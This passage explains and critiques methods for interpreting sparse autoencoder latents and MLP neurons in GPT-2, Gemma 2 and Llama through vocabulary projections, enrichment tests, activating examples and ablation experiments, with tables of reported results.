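| Partition | high | positive | low | tokens with or without a leading space or capital |
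| Local context | low | high | high | closing brackets, closing quotation marks |

The category names don't mean exactly the same thing for latents as for neurons. A suppression neuron has high kurtosis because it strongly lowers a small set of tokens, whereas a suppression latent has low kurtosis and lowers a larger group less sharply. Bloom and Lin doubted that a clear boundary separates suppression latents from partition latents. GPT-2's vocabulary may blur the boundary, because about 66% of its tokens begin with a space. A latent that promotes the other third has positive skewness and looks like a partition latent. Reversing its direction would promote the tokens that begin with a space, make the skewness negative, and make the latent look more like a suppression latent.

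Latent 4467 shows why the top ten tokens are not enough to interpret this kind of latent. Its dashboard gives no obvious clue to what it does. When Bloom and Lin split the histogram by whether each token begins with a space, the two groups separated clearly. The latent promotes tokens without a leading space, which in GPT-2 are often the later pieces of a word.

They did not count how many latents belong to each type or give exact thresholds for telling the types apart, and they studied only layer 8 in detail. The four types therefore describe what one can find in the plots, and how much of a dictionary they cover is still unknown.

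In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) proposed high kurtosis as a sign that a direction stands for a single concept. They examined neurons in Llama 2 and OLMo that earlier researchers had tied to specific concepts. The median concept neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers in Llama 2, and 95% in OLMo. Some of this gap is unsurprising, since the concept neurons are known for their coherent token lists. But ablating them also made the models worse at producing knowledge about the concepts, which a coherent token list doesn't guarantee.

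Avrahamy and colleagues then used kurtosis to split one neuron into several directions. They repeatedly rotate the neuron's weight vector to raise its kurtosis, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. They had to exclude under-trained tokens with extreme embeddings, because the optimization otherwise drifted towards them. High kurtosis can therefore come from a few under-trained tokens as well as from a concept, so a ranking of latents by kurtosis should exclude these tokens too.

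To test the directions, a language model wrote texts to fit each description, and a direction passed if the neuron fired more strongly on those texts than on neutral ones. Between 46% and 71% of the directions passed, depending on the model and layer, compared with 33% to 49% of the sparse autoencoder latents that best matched the same neurons. The descriptions drew on activating texts as well as token lists, so the results do not depend on the weights alone. Repeatedly reading off and removing the top tokens of the neuron's ordinary projection did no better than chance.

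### Testing a whole set of tokens

A latent can slightly promote hundreds of related tokens without putting any recognisable group in its top ten. To detect this, Bloom and Lin adapted gene set enrichment analysis, which biologists use to check whether a known group of genes, such as those involved in insulin signalling, tends to sit near the top or bottom of a ranking. Token set enrichment checks whether a known group of tokens tends to sit near the top or bottom of a latent's vocabulary projection.

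The researcher first writes down the sets of tokens to test, such as all tokens made of digits. For each latent, the procedure ranks the whole vocabulary by score and walks down the list from the top, keeping a running sum. The sum rises at every token that belongs to the set and falls at every token that doesn't. In the simplest version, with $|S|$ tokens in the set, the sum after $k$ tokens is

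$$R(k) = \frac{\text{members among the top } k}{|S|} - \frac{\text{non-members among the top } k}{V - |S|}$$

The running sum starts and ends at zero, and the enrichment score is its value furthest from zero. The score is 1 if the set fills the top of the ranking and −1 if it fills the bottom. If the members are scattered evenly, the sum stays close to zero.

A vocabulary of eight tokens is enough to show how the score behaves and can go wrong. The set should contain only verbs ending in "-ing", but suppose an automatic tagger has also included "String".

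| Rank | Token | Running sum with "String" in the set | Running sum without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | " running" | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 2 | " eating" | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 3 | " table" | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 4 | " going" | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 5 | " blue" | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 6 | " of" | 0 | 0.40 |
| 7 | "String" | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 8 | " cat" | 0 | 0 |

One wrong label cuts the score from 0.80 to 0.50, although the latent's ranking is the same in both columns.

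Bloom and Lin ran into this problem with latent 5382, which had the highest enrichment score among the verb sets they tried. The set contained 1,873 tokens that a standard language-processing toolkit had tagged as "-ing" verbs. The latent clearly promotes such verbs, and its top ten tokens show no narrower theme. The outliers in the set were " Viking", "Ring" and "String", which the toolkit had mislabelled and the latent does not promote.

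Latent 89 scored highly in the test for the set of all 2,775 tokens written entirely in capitals, and the histogram confirmed that it raises many of them, including longer ones. The dashboard alone suggests a latent for two-letter abbreviations, because the tokens that latent 89 raises most consist of a space and two capital letters.

The test can also match a latent to the wrong set. Latent 18006 scored highly for both past participles and past-tense verbs, because the two sets overlap and many English verbs use one form for both. Only pairs such as "began" and "begun" could show whether the latent promotes one set more than the other. Bloom and Lin also tried lists of boys' and girls' first names, but they needed to see the texts on which the resulting latents fire to make sense of those latents.

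A more basic limit is that someone has to choose the token sets in advance, so a latent that promotes an unlisted group won't score highly, however coherent the group is. To keep the plots manageable, Bloom and Lin also tested only the 5,000 latents with the highest skewness, which makes suppression latents harder to find because their skewness is negative.

Bloom and Lin set no threshold for significance. They tested 5,000 latents against nine token sets, five based on spelling and four on verb forms, which makes 45,000 comparisons. At the usual 5% level, about 2,250 would look significant by chance if there were no real effects. Biologists normally correct for this, but Bloom and Lin did not, and treated high scores as candidates to inspect by hand.

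Some sets also scored higher than others across latents in general. Set size did not seem to be the cause, since the 413 base-form verbs scored lower than the 216 past-tense verbs. Raw scores therefore can't be compared between sets. One remedy would be to run the test on random vectors, as Geva and colleagues did when they measured how often people find themes in meaningless token lists.

### Counting coherent token lists

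To count the latents with coherent token lists, Liu and Deng needed a rule that could label every latent in every layer without a person or a language model reading the lists. They computed 23 statistics of the projection and chose three that were only moderately correlated with each other. The rule labels a latent coherent only if it passes all three.

The first criterion compares spelling. The Levenshtein distance between two tokens is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Their similarity is 1 minus the ratio of this distance to the longer token's length. It is 0.8 for "http" and "https", 0.63 for "freezer" and "freezing", and 0 for "freezer" and "cold". A latent's score is the average similarity over all 45 pairs among its top ten tokens.

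The second criterion is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the same ten tokens, which reflects whether the model represents them as related. This measure is somewhat inflated in Gemma 2, which uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to compute output logits. Ten rows of that matrix that all score highly against one vector tend to resemble each other, so even a random vector's top ten tokens would show some similarity.

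The third criterion is that the top 100 scores have low entropy after a softmax. The entropy ranges from 0, when one token has all the probability, to about 4.6, when all 100 tokens are equally likely.

Liu and Deng call a latent "semantic" if it passes all three criteria, but "token-coherent" is more accurate, because the criteria concern only the token list. In a sample of passing latents from layer 27 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, one promotes words about cold and refrigeration, another promotes "trust", "distrust" and "mistrust", and a third promotes the word "your" in several languages. A fourth promotes " Ex", " ex", "EX", " exh" and " exc", which are similar in spelling but not in meaning. The rule could also reject lists that people would find coherent, such as the names of the planets, which have little spelling in common.

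Liu and Deng normalize each decoder vector by itself, so the entropy can be extremely low. For example, the top ten scores of the "your" latent run from 88.4 to 53.5, and its entropy is 0.0006. In a real context, the latent promotes any one token less decisively.

None of the three measures has a natural cutoff. In layer 27 of the larger Gemma 2, each has a single broad peak, with no dip separating coherent lists from the rest. Liu and Deng therefore inspected samples by hand, set each threshold at its measure's median in one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, and used the same three thresholds in every other layer. Half of the latents in the chosen layer therefore pass each criterion by construction. If the criteria were unrelated, 12.5% would pass all three, and if they always agreed, 50% would. The share that passes all three in that layer mainly reflects how strongly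 the criteria overlap.

Liu and Deng repeated the count with looser and stricter thresholds. The table gives the share of latents that pass all three, averaged over all layers.

| Share of the chosen layer that passes each criterion | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 50.4% | 50.5% | 33.4% |
| 60% | 32.3% | 33.7% | 25.8% |
| 50% (their choice) | 24.0% | 25.6% | 20.8% |
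| 40% | 17.9% | 18.9% | 15.4% |
| 25% | 9.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% |

For the larger Gemma 2, the share of latents that have a meaning could be anywhere from a tenth to a half, so 25.6% is not a reliable figure for it. Comparing the models is also risky because each has its own thresholds. The entropy cutoff is 0.55 for Gemma 2 9B, which is lower than the entropy of an even split between two tokens, and 2.91 for Llama 3.1, which is roughly that of an even split among 18. A list of tokens that passes in Llama may therefore be far less concentrated than one that passes in Gemma.

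The ranking of layers by pass rate is much less sensitive to the threshold. Over the whole range of thresholds, it kept a rank correlation of at least 0.95 with the ranking at the median. The rule is thus better suited to comparing layers within a model than to estimating how many latents are coherent.

To check the rule, Liu and Deng asked another language model, Llama 3 70B, whether a latent's top five tokens expressed one coherent meaning, without showing it the rule's result. They drew 1,000 passing and 1,000 failing latents from each of eight layers per model, and did the same for a second projection that compares encoder vectors with the embedding matrix. Agreement between Llama 3 70B and the rule was high, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

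But the samples made agreement between the rule and the judge easier to reach. Every "passing" latent met all three criteria and every "failing" latent missed all three, so the judge never rated one that met only one or two. If about as many latents miss all three as meet all three, which is plausible with cutoffs at the median, the untested latents make up about half of the dictionary. The choice of threshold also matters most for these latents. In Gemma 2 9B, the judge found about 14% of the failing latents' lists coherent, so the rule misses some coherent lists.

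The judge and the rule also worked from the same list. Their agreement supports using the rule in place of a reader who decides whether tokens belong together. It cannot show that the tokens describe what the latent does, because neither the judge nor the rule had information about when the latent fires or how the model's output changes when it does. Liu and Deng addressed the effect on output separately, with ablations.

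### Latents that share a first letter

A latent can have an obvious role in the output even if the tokens it promotes or suppresses have no common meaning. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) examined layer 25, the last layer of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and found 114 "alphabet latents", which promote or suppress tokens according to their first letter. They took the 100 highest-scoring and 100 lowest-scoring tokens for each latent and kept the latent if at least 90% of either group began with the same character, ignoring any leading space.

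Of the 100 tokens that latent 15287 affects most, 98 begin with the letter R, including " RI", " rb" and " RS". One of the exceptions is "getR", a fragment of program code. The latent fires on 16% of all tokens. A narrower latent covers tokens that begin with "br", such as " Bra" and "Br", and fires on only 0.6% of tokens. Sun and colleagues suggest that the dictionary has split a broad letter latent into more specific ones, possibly according to how common each letter combination is.

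Llama 3 70B would probably have rejected many of these lists, because Liu and Deng's instructions told it to treat tokens that share only a few letters as incoherent. Yet the lists are probably a good guide to what alphabet latents do, because layer 25 has no later layers that could change a latent's effect. Sun and colleagues could also test for a shared letter without reading each list, because the candidate sets were obvious in advance.

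Other latents in the same layer have lists of promoted tokens that reveal almost nothing. The unembedding barely responds to some directions in the residual stream, and Sun and colleagues measured how much of each latent's encoder vector lies along the ten directions it responds to least. Only 0.4% of latents passed their threshold of 0.2, but three-quarters of those fire on more than a tenth of all tokens. The tokens they promote are mostly under-trained fragments. At least one pair of these latents still changes how confident the model is in its next token, largely through the final normalization.

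Gurnee and colleagues had found a similar neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium. Its scores across the vocabulary varied less than those of any other neuron in the model, although its weights were among the largest. When they forced it to fire strongly, the final normalization shrank the logits and the model's predictions became less certain, but the correct next token's rank barely changed. A flat vocabulary projection is therefore weak evidence that a latent has no effect on the output.

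## Comparisons with the texts that activate a latent

A coherent token list may show what a latent does, or it may only reflect a chance alignment between those tokens and its decoder vector. Activating examples provide a separate check because they depend on the encoder vector and on real text, neither of which is used in the vocabulary projection. If a latent's top tokens are all about masonry and it fires in texts about building materials, the match is probably not a coincidence. But activating examples show when a latent fires, not which tokens it promotes, so a mismatch doesn't mean that either kind of evidence is wrong.

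### Why the two can differ

Activating examples show the text the model has read when a latent fires, while the projection concerns the token that may come next. The two need not be about the same subject, because autoencoder training only rewards accurate reconstructions that use few latents. Anyone comparing them on a dashboard should look at both the highlighted token and the one after it.

The tokens a latent promotes match its activating texts most closely when the latent represents a topic. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a latent in layer 3 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 whose activating examples concern genres of storytelling such as horror, drama and fantasy. Its top tokens suggest the same genres. A text about horror films will probably use more horror-related words soon, so promoting them should improve the model's predictions on average, even if the latent doesn't indicate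 which word comes next.

Other latents fire just before the tokens they promote. Latent 89 in GPT-2 small, which raises the scores of tokens in capitals, seems to be one of them. Bloom and Lin looked at its activations on Neuronpedia and found that it appeared to improve the model's predictions immediately before tokens in capitals, and not only two-letter ones. A reader has to look at the tokens after each activation to see this pattern.

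Sometimes the texts that activate a latent have no visible relation to the output it promotes. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, describe a latent in the first layer of Gemma 2 that fires on "progress" and related forms. When they amplified it, the model favoured British English forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". They had good evidence for both descriptions but found no connection between them.

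A latent can also fire in one kind of context and add a different concept to it. The main example from Gur-Arieh and colleagues fires mostly in sentences about competition in business and finance, and it promotes the concept of war. Someone who saw only the activating examples might label it "business competition" and expect business text when steering with it, or, if they saw only the promoted tokens, expect it to fire in news reports about battles. Together, the examples and tokens suggest that the latent helps complete phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

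Suppose a sentence about two companies competing to buy a third has reached the words "has turned into a bidding". The context activates the latent, and its decoder vector raises the logit of "war". In a sentence about a real battle, the latent would stay inactive, and other parts of the model would have to promote "war". If this explanation is right, ablating the latent should make "war" less likely after "bidding" but not after "civil".

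The promoted tokens can also improve a label based on activating examples. Latent 5635 in layer 19 of the same Gemma model had the label "References to political events and milestones". A blog version of the study, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, lists the words that activate it most as "Inauguration", "Election", "Race", "funeral" and "opening". Funerals and races are not especially political, but they happen on particular dates. The promoted tokens are "week", "weekend", "day", "month" and "year", which fit phrases such as "election year" and "inauguration day". The latent probably responds to scheduled events in general, so the original label was too narrow.

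### Two latents related to gender

Bloom and Lin searched GPT-2 small for latents that promote first names, using lists of the 300 most common American names for boys and for girls. For two of the latents they found, the token list alone can mislead.

Latent 18206 promotes girls' names, including " Nicole", " Louise" and "Lynn", which were not on the list of 300. It often fires on girls' names that are already in the text, although the obvious reading of the promoted tokens is that it predicts a girl's name as the next word, for example after "her sister". It fires especially strongly on the second token of a split name, such as the "ole" in "Carole", which GPT-2 reads as " Car" and "ole". The token "ole" alone doesn't activate it, but " Carol" does.

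One girl's name rarely directly follows another, so predicting one can't be the latent's main function. A simpler explanation is that the latent marks the current word as a girl's name. GPT-2 has tied embeddings, so a direction that does this will also tend to raise the scores of girls' names as next tokens. Bloom and Lin suggest that the latent may help the model treat a split name as one word, but they are not sure what it does.

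Latent 2896 had a high enrichment score for boys' names but not for girls' names, so it appeared to predict male names. However, common boys' names are not its most promoted tokens, and it also promotes titles such as "Mr" and less common male names. Its ten most suppressed tokens are strongly associated with women, which is unusual because the suppressed tokens on a dashboard rarely have a clear theme. Bloom and Lin concluded that the latent often fires on punctuation after a male pronoun such as "he" or "his". It may track the gender of the person under discussion, which would help the model choose the next pronoun or title. Neither the enrichment score nor the list of promoted tokens suggests this.

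### Descriptions from inputs and from outputs

Individual examples can't show how often each kind of evidence is right, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues generated and tested descriptions for 9,600 latents, sampling 40 at random per layer from every dictionary. The dictionaries were trained on the residual stream and the MLP layers of Gemma 2 2B (about 16,000 and 65,000 latents), Llama 3.1 8B (32,000) and GPT-2 small (32,000 and 128,000). They also tested 2,560 ordinary MLP neurons, 80 per layer, from the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B.

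They compared three ways of producing a description, each of which uses the language model GPT-4o mini to write it:

- **MaxAct** uses activating examples. GPT-4o mini sees the five texts on which the latent fires most strongly, with the activation at each token. For most latents, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used descriptions that Neuronpedia had already published. They generated 1,080 themselves as a check, and these did about as well as Neuronpedia's.
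- **VocabProj** uses the vocabulary projection. GPT-4o mini sees the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens, with instructions to look for a common theme and disregard noise.
- **TokenChange** uses an intervention. The model processes 32 random passages of 32 tokens each, first normally and then with the latent's activation fixed at a high value. GPT-4o mini sees the 20 tokens whose logits rise most and the 20 whose logits fall most, averaged over all positions.

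Unlike VocabProj, TokenChange includes indirect effects. But it measures them in random text, where the latent would usually be off, so its token list may not match the latent's effects in texts that activate it. Neither method separates promoted from suppressed concepts in its descriptions, so a VocabProj description could partly reflect tokens that the latent makes less likely.

Much of the appeal of the two output-based methods is that they need less computation than MaxAct, which first has to run the model on a corpus. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimated that MaxAct needs about 140 times as much computation as VocabProj and 390 times as much as TokenChange to describe every MLP neuron in Gemma 2 2B. This estimate assumes a corpus of only 3.2 million tokens, and a larger one would widen the gap.

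The input-based evaluation tests whether a description identifies the texts that activate the latent. Gemini 1.5 Pro uses the description to write five sentences that should activate the latent and five unrelated ones. The description passes if the latent's highest activation in each sentence is greater, on average, for the first five. This test is lenient because one activating token in the first five sentences is enough to pass if the unrelated sentences don't activate the latent at all.

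A useless description should pass more often for a neuron than for a sparse latent. Most sentences don't activate a given sparse latent anywhere, so both averages will often be zero and the description will fail. Neurons are active to some degree on almost any text, so a useless description of a neuron should pass about half the time. This probably explains much of the gap between neurons and latents in the results, and makes their input scores hard to compare.

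The output-based evaluation tests whether the description fits the latent's effect on generated text. The model continues three short openings, such as "I think" and "We", for up to 25 tokens with the latent's activation fixed at each of four values, which gives 12 texts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose these values to change the model's next-token probabilities by a set amount. Two of the values are negative, although a sparse autoencoder's activations are never negative. They generated two more sets of 12 texts by amplifying two random latents, then asked GPT-4o mini which of the three sets matched the description, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

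The table shows the percentage of descriptions that passed each evaluation, averaged over layers and dictionary sizes. The first number in each cell is for the input-based evaluation and the second is for the output-based one. The 95% confidence intervals extend 1.3 to 2.8 percentage points on either side.

| Evidence behind the description | Gemma 2 residual stream | Gemma 2 MLP | Llama 3.1 residual stream | Llama 3.1 Instruct neurons |
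|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| TokenChange | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
| MaxAct and VocabProj, raw data | 66.9 / 52.0 | 56.6 / 38.6 | 36.9 / 68.9 | 86.7 / 40.7 |
| VocabProj and TokenChange, raw data | 53.1 / 63.0 | 24.3 / 46.6 | 20.9 / 67.4 | 72.4 / 44.3 |
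| All three, raw data | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
| All three, descriptions joined | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

MaxAct does better than VocabProj on the input-based evaluation in every column. The gap is only 6.5 points for Gemma 2's residual stream, which is why Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that methods that need less compute can sometimes replace MaxAct. But the gap is almost 30 points for Gemma 2's MLP latents and 33 for GPT-2's, so a token list is a poor guide to what activates an MLP latent.

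Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that the output-based methods describe a latent's effect better than MaxAct does, but the results for VocabProj are less consistent. On the output-based evaluation, it clearly beats MaxAct for Gemma 2's residual stream and for the Llama neurons, but clearly loses for Llama's residual stream, where it scores 64.2% and MaxAct scores 71.8%. In the other four comparisons (Gemma 2's MLP latents, Llama's MLP latents and both kinds of GPT-2 latent), the difference is at most 4.3 points and the confidence intervals overlap.

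VocabProj scores about 56.5% for Gemma 2's residual stream, which is what a judge would score by recognising the right texts for 35% of latents and guessing for the rest. For Gemma 2's MLP latents, the equivalent share is only 6%, and MaxAct does no better than chance. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLP layers change the residual stream gradually, which could make their latents harder to steer.

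Better descriptions of the inputs don't solve this problem. The research organisation Transluce has a more elaborate version of MaxAct that generates several descriptions and keeps the best. On the Llama neurons, it had the highest input score of any method, 89.8%, but its output score was 39.0%, still below VocabProj's 45.8%.

### Why combining the methods helps

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the methods either by giving GPT-4o mini all the raw data at once to write a single description, or by joining the methods' finished descriptions. Combinations of all three methods usually did best, although VocabProj alone had the highest output score for the Llama neurons.

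The main reason is that activating examples and promoted tokens contain different information, and each evaluation mostly tests one of them. Adding the token list to the activating examples also raised the input score, from 56.6% to 66.9% for Gemma 2's residual stream. When a latent fires on a topic and promotes words from the same topic, the list gives Gemini more words to put in its sentences, and one of them is enough to activate the latent.

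Adding activating examples to the token list doesn't always improve the output score. For the same latents, it lowered the score from 56.5% to 52.0%, perhaps because GPT-4o mini wrote mainly about the inputs when given both. Joining the descriptions avoids this because it leaves the part about the outputs unchanged. The joined descriptions had the highest output scores for all three sets of latents in the table, but their input scores were much lower than those of descriptions from the raw data. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspect that the format of the descriptions explains the difference.

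Newer labelling systems have adopted the two-sided approach. *Automating interpretability with agents* lists latents best understood through their outputs among the cases where automatic labels fail. Its labelling agent can therefore look up the tokens a latent promotes and steer with the latent before settling on an explanation.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that their output-based evaluation is fairly noisy and that the descriptions are sensitive to prompt wording. To check whether GPT-4o mini could replace human judges, they gave three graduate students the same task for 100 latents, and a statistical test supported using the model. Six graduate students also rated descriptions of 100 Gemma 2 latents directly. They preferred MaxAct for inputs, VocabProj for outputs and the combined descriptions for both, though VocabProj's output ratings were slightly lower than expected.

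The evaluation also provides little evidence about a latent's usual role, because it forces the latent on at every position, after openings unrelated to it. For the "war" latent, it could show that steering with the latent makes the model write about war, but not that the latent helps the model complete "bidding war".

### How often the two sides agree

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of 100 latents by hand. They took 50 from MLP dictionaries and 50 from residual-stream dictionaries, all for Gemma 2 2B, and sorted the pairs into four groups:

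| Relation | Share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | Both descriptions give the same concept |
| Composition | 23% | They cover different aspects that make sense together, as with events and dates |
| Abstraction | 23% | The promoted tokens suggest a broader concept than the activating examples |
| Different | 13% | The descriptions have no clear relation |

Their example of abstraction is a latent in layer 21 that fires on text about bird species and wildlife, while its top tokens suggest birdwatching and ornithology more generally. Distinguishing "abstraction" from "similar" takes judgment, so a different reader could arrive at different shares for the two.

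The 41% figure covers only descriptions that had passed both evaluations, so it is not an estimate for latents in general. The filter probably favours agreement. A description written from promoted tokens can pass the input-based evaluation only if it leads to sentences that activate the latent, which is more likely when the promoted tokens resemble the activating text. Latents with meaningless token lists should also be filtered out more often.

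Some mismatches may come from the descriptions rather than the latents. The example of a "different" pair is latent 1450 in layer 19. Its MaxAct description, "mentions of notable locations, organizations, or events", is vague enough to fit a large share of news articles. Its VocabProj description is about self-reflection, purpose and generalization. TokenChange gives the term "general", which suggests that GPT-4o mini may have built the elaborate VocabProj theme from a few forms of one word.

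Liu and colleagues later used a stricter definition of agreement and found less of it. They built an agent that describes a latent's inputs and outputs, then tests and revises the descriptions for up to ten rounds. They applied it to 250 residual-stream latents from five layers of Gemma 2 2B, and both descriptions passed the tests for 215 of them. In 29.3% of these, the two descriptions expressed the same core concept. In 63.7%, the concepts were different but related, as with a latent that fires on tourism and promotes "Malibu", "Kauai" and "Puglia". In the remaining 7%, the concepts had no clear connection.

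These figures come from interventions in the texts that activate each latent, so they describe its outputs more directly than a projection would. The categories are still uncertain, since two researchers who independently labelled 40 latents chose the same category for 70% of them. The agent also revises its proposed connection until a language model accepts it, which may lead it to label some coincidences as "related" concepts. Even so, both studies suggest that a label for a latent's inputs often fails to describe its outputs, and vice versa.

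### Reviving "dead" latents

Activating examples are also limited by the corpus they are drawn from. Some latents, called dead latents, never fire on any text in the sample, so they have no activating examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that up to 29% of latents were dead by this standard in some of the Gemma 2 dictionaries. A dead latent's decoder vector can still be projected onto the vocabulary.

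"Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions" describes an attempt to activate 1,850 dead latents from Gemma 2 2B with prompts based on their VocabProj and TokenChange results. For each latent, Gemini wrote 150 sentences from the descriptions. Another 1,450 prompts were short sequences of tokens from the two methods' lists, including tokens from the bottom. A latent counted as revived if any of the prompts activated it.

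This revived 491 latents from the residual stream (62%) and 85 from MLP layers (9.1%). These counts and percentages imply a total of about 1,730 latents, fewer than the 1,850 in the sample. Of the revived latents, 423 (73%) activated on a prompt of just two tokens: the marker that opens every text and one token from the lists. Only 70 activated on one of Gemini's sentences.

The result shows that many latents that look dead can still fire, and that their token lists help find inputs that activate them. These latents look dead partly because the sample is small. Liu and colleagues report a sample of 4.7 million tokens for each Gemma 2 2B layer they studied on Neuronpedia. The model's vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, many of them rare, so a latent that responds to one rare token could easily look dead.

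Reviving these latents doesn't show that the token lists correctly describe their effect on the output. Because Gemma 2 ties its embeddings, the input embedding of a high-scoring token points in a similar direction to the decoder vector. The residual stream carries that embedding forward, so if the latent's encoder vector resembles its decoder vector, the token may activate the latent because of this similarity alone. An MLP's output doesn't contain the embedding, which would help explain why so few MLP latents revived. With over a thousand prompts per latent, some would probably also have worked by chance. Running the same number of prompts built from random tokens would show how many.

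The evidence is stronger for latent 64628 in layer 23, a revived latent that promotes tokens related to games and players. It fired on a sentence about "player agency" and "branching narratives", and when Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplified it, the model wrote about game tutorials, game balance and a night of bowling. The token list, the activating sentence and the generated text all relate to games, although the evidence about what activates the latent is only one sentence.

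Testing single tokens can also miss what a latent responds to. Liu and colleagues ran almost the whole Gemma 2 vocabulary through the model, one token at a time after the opening marker. One latent in layer 18 didn't respond to any of the 255,994 tokens. When they put "Despite" before each token, 39 tokens activated the latent, including "soundness" and "flawless". Liu and Deng's weight-based projection of the encoder vector onto the input embeddings has a similar weakness, because it compares the latent with individual tokens without context.

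Neuronpedia's 45 examples for another latent in layer 18 mostly showed it firing on the English word "the". In the same scan, its strongest activations came from "InThe" and "inthe", along with "Nei", "Nella" and "Nel", Italian forms of "in the". Comparing the promoted tokens with the 45 examples alone would have left out these inputs.

Some latents have no good description in terms of tokens. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of latents that track a token's position in the text. Activating examples could reveal such a latent, because it would fire at the same position whatever the words were. The vocabulary projection would still give 50 top tokens and 50 bottom ones, and VocabProj prompts GPT-4o mini to find a theme in them without the option to answer that there is none.

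## Experiments that remove or amplify a latent

Ablation and steering can test whether a latent affects the model's output as its token list suggests. If " freezer" heads the list, removing the latent should lower the logit of " freezer", and amplifying it should raise that logit. Both experiments run the whole model, so their results include the indirect effects that the vocabulary projection leaves out.

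### Ablating token-coherent latents

Liu and Deng ablated latents whose token lists pass their three criteria for coherence. They used 100 of these latents from each of eight layers in Gemma 2 9B and eight in Llama 3.1 8B. For each latent, they took the Neuronpedia text that activates it most strongly and cut the text off at the token where the activation peaks, so that the model's next prediction comes from that position. They recorded the logit of the latent's top projected token, set the latent's activation to zero, and recorded the logit again.

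For comparison, they ablated a second latent, the partner, on the same text and measured how much this changed the logit of the coherent latent's top token. The partner had to fail all three criteria, fire at the same position as the coherent latent, and have a decoder vector whose length was within 5% of the coherent latent's. Some latents had no suitable partner, so every layer has fewer than 100 pairs. The table gives results for nine of the 16 layers. The win rate is the share of pairs in which removing the coherent latent changed the logit more than removing its partner did.

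| Model and layer | Pairs | Median change, coherent latent | Median change, partner | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 5 | 89 | 1.36 | 0.04 | 92% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 10 | 99 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 96% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 93 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 97% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 30 | 96 | 2.13 | 0.05 | 95% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 40 | 83 | 7.13 | 0.03 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 92 | 1.21 | 0.11 | 92% |
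| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | 65 | 2.93 | 0.09 | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 26 | 57 | 3.60 | 0.13 | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 30 | 51 | 4.64 | 0.09 | 88% |

Across all 16 layers, the win rate was between 88% and 100%. A logit change of 0.82 alters a token's odds relative to a token whose logit stays the same by a factor of about 2.3, and a change of 7.13 alters them by a factor of about 1,250. So on these texts, a coherent latent usually has a substantial effect on its top token, even after the later layers have responded. The Llama sample begins halfway through the model, so it doesn't cover the early layers, where almost no latents pass the criteria.

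### Problems with the comparison

The comparison favored the coherent latent over its partner. Liu and Deng scored both on the coherent latent's top token, and there is no reason to expect an unrelated latent to affect " freezer". The projection also predicts that removing the partner will affect the partner's own top token, but Liu and Deng did not measure this. The experiment therefore can't show whether the projection predicts effects better for coherent latents than for others.

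The two latents also probably differed in how much they added to the residual stream. Liu and Deng describe the removed contributions as similar in size, but a contribution's size is the length of the decoder vector multiplied by the activation, and they matched only the length. Training keeps all decoder vectors in the Gemma dictionaries at length one, so any two latents would match. The coherent latent was at the highest activation in Neuronpedia's sample, while its partner only had to be active.

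This invented example illustrates how much these two choices could matter. Latent A has an activation of 40 and a score of 1 for " freezer". Latent B has an activation of 4, a score of 0.01 for " freezer" and a score of 0.8 for its own top token. The final scale is 8, and the later layers do nothing.

| Comparison | Change from removing A | Change from removing B |
|---|---|---|
| Both scored on " freezer", as in the experiment | 5 | 0.005 |
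| Each scored on its own top token | 5 | 0.4 |
| Each scored on its own top token, both at an activation of 40 | 5 | 4 |

The projection describes A and B equally well in this example, yet A wins the first comparison by a factor of 1,000.

Liu and Deng also discarded the sign of the change. Ablating a latent that promotes a token should lower that token's logit, but they counted an equally large rise the same. The sign matters most in the early layers of Gemma 2, where a latent may simply mark the current word. Suppose a latent marks the current word as " freezer" and, because of the tied embeddings, has " freezer" at the top of its list. The text in the experiment would end on " freezer", and the model would have to predict the next word. Later layers could use the latent to make a second " freezer" less likely, and ablating it would then raise the logit for " freezer". The median of 1.36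 at layer 5 could include many such cases.

A second measurement avoids the problem of the shared token. Liu and Deng calculated the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after each ablation, which measures how much the probabilities over the whole vocabulary change. The median was between 0.02 and 0.38 for coherent latents, and between 0.0001 and 0.005 for their partners. This is better evidence that the coherent latents mattered more to the model's predictions on these texts, although the difference in activation could explain some or all of the gap. The KL divergence also doesn't show whether the tokens whose probabilities changed were the ones on the list.

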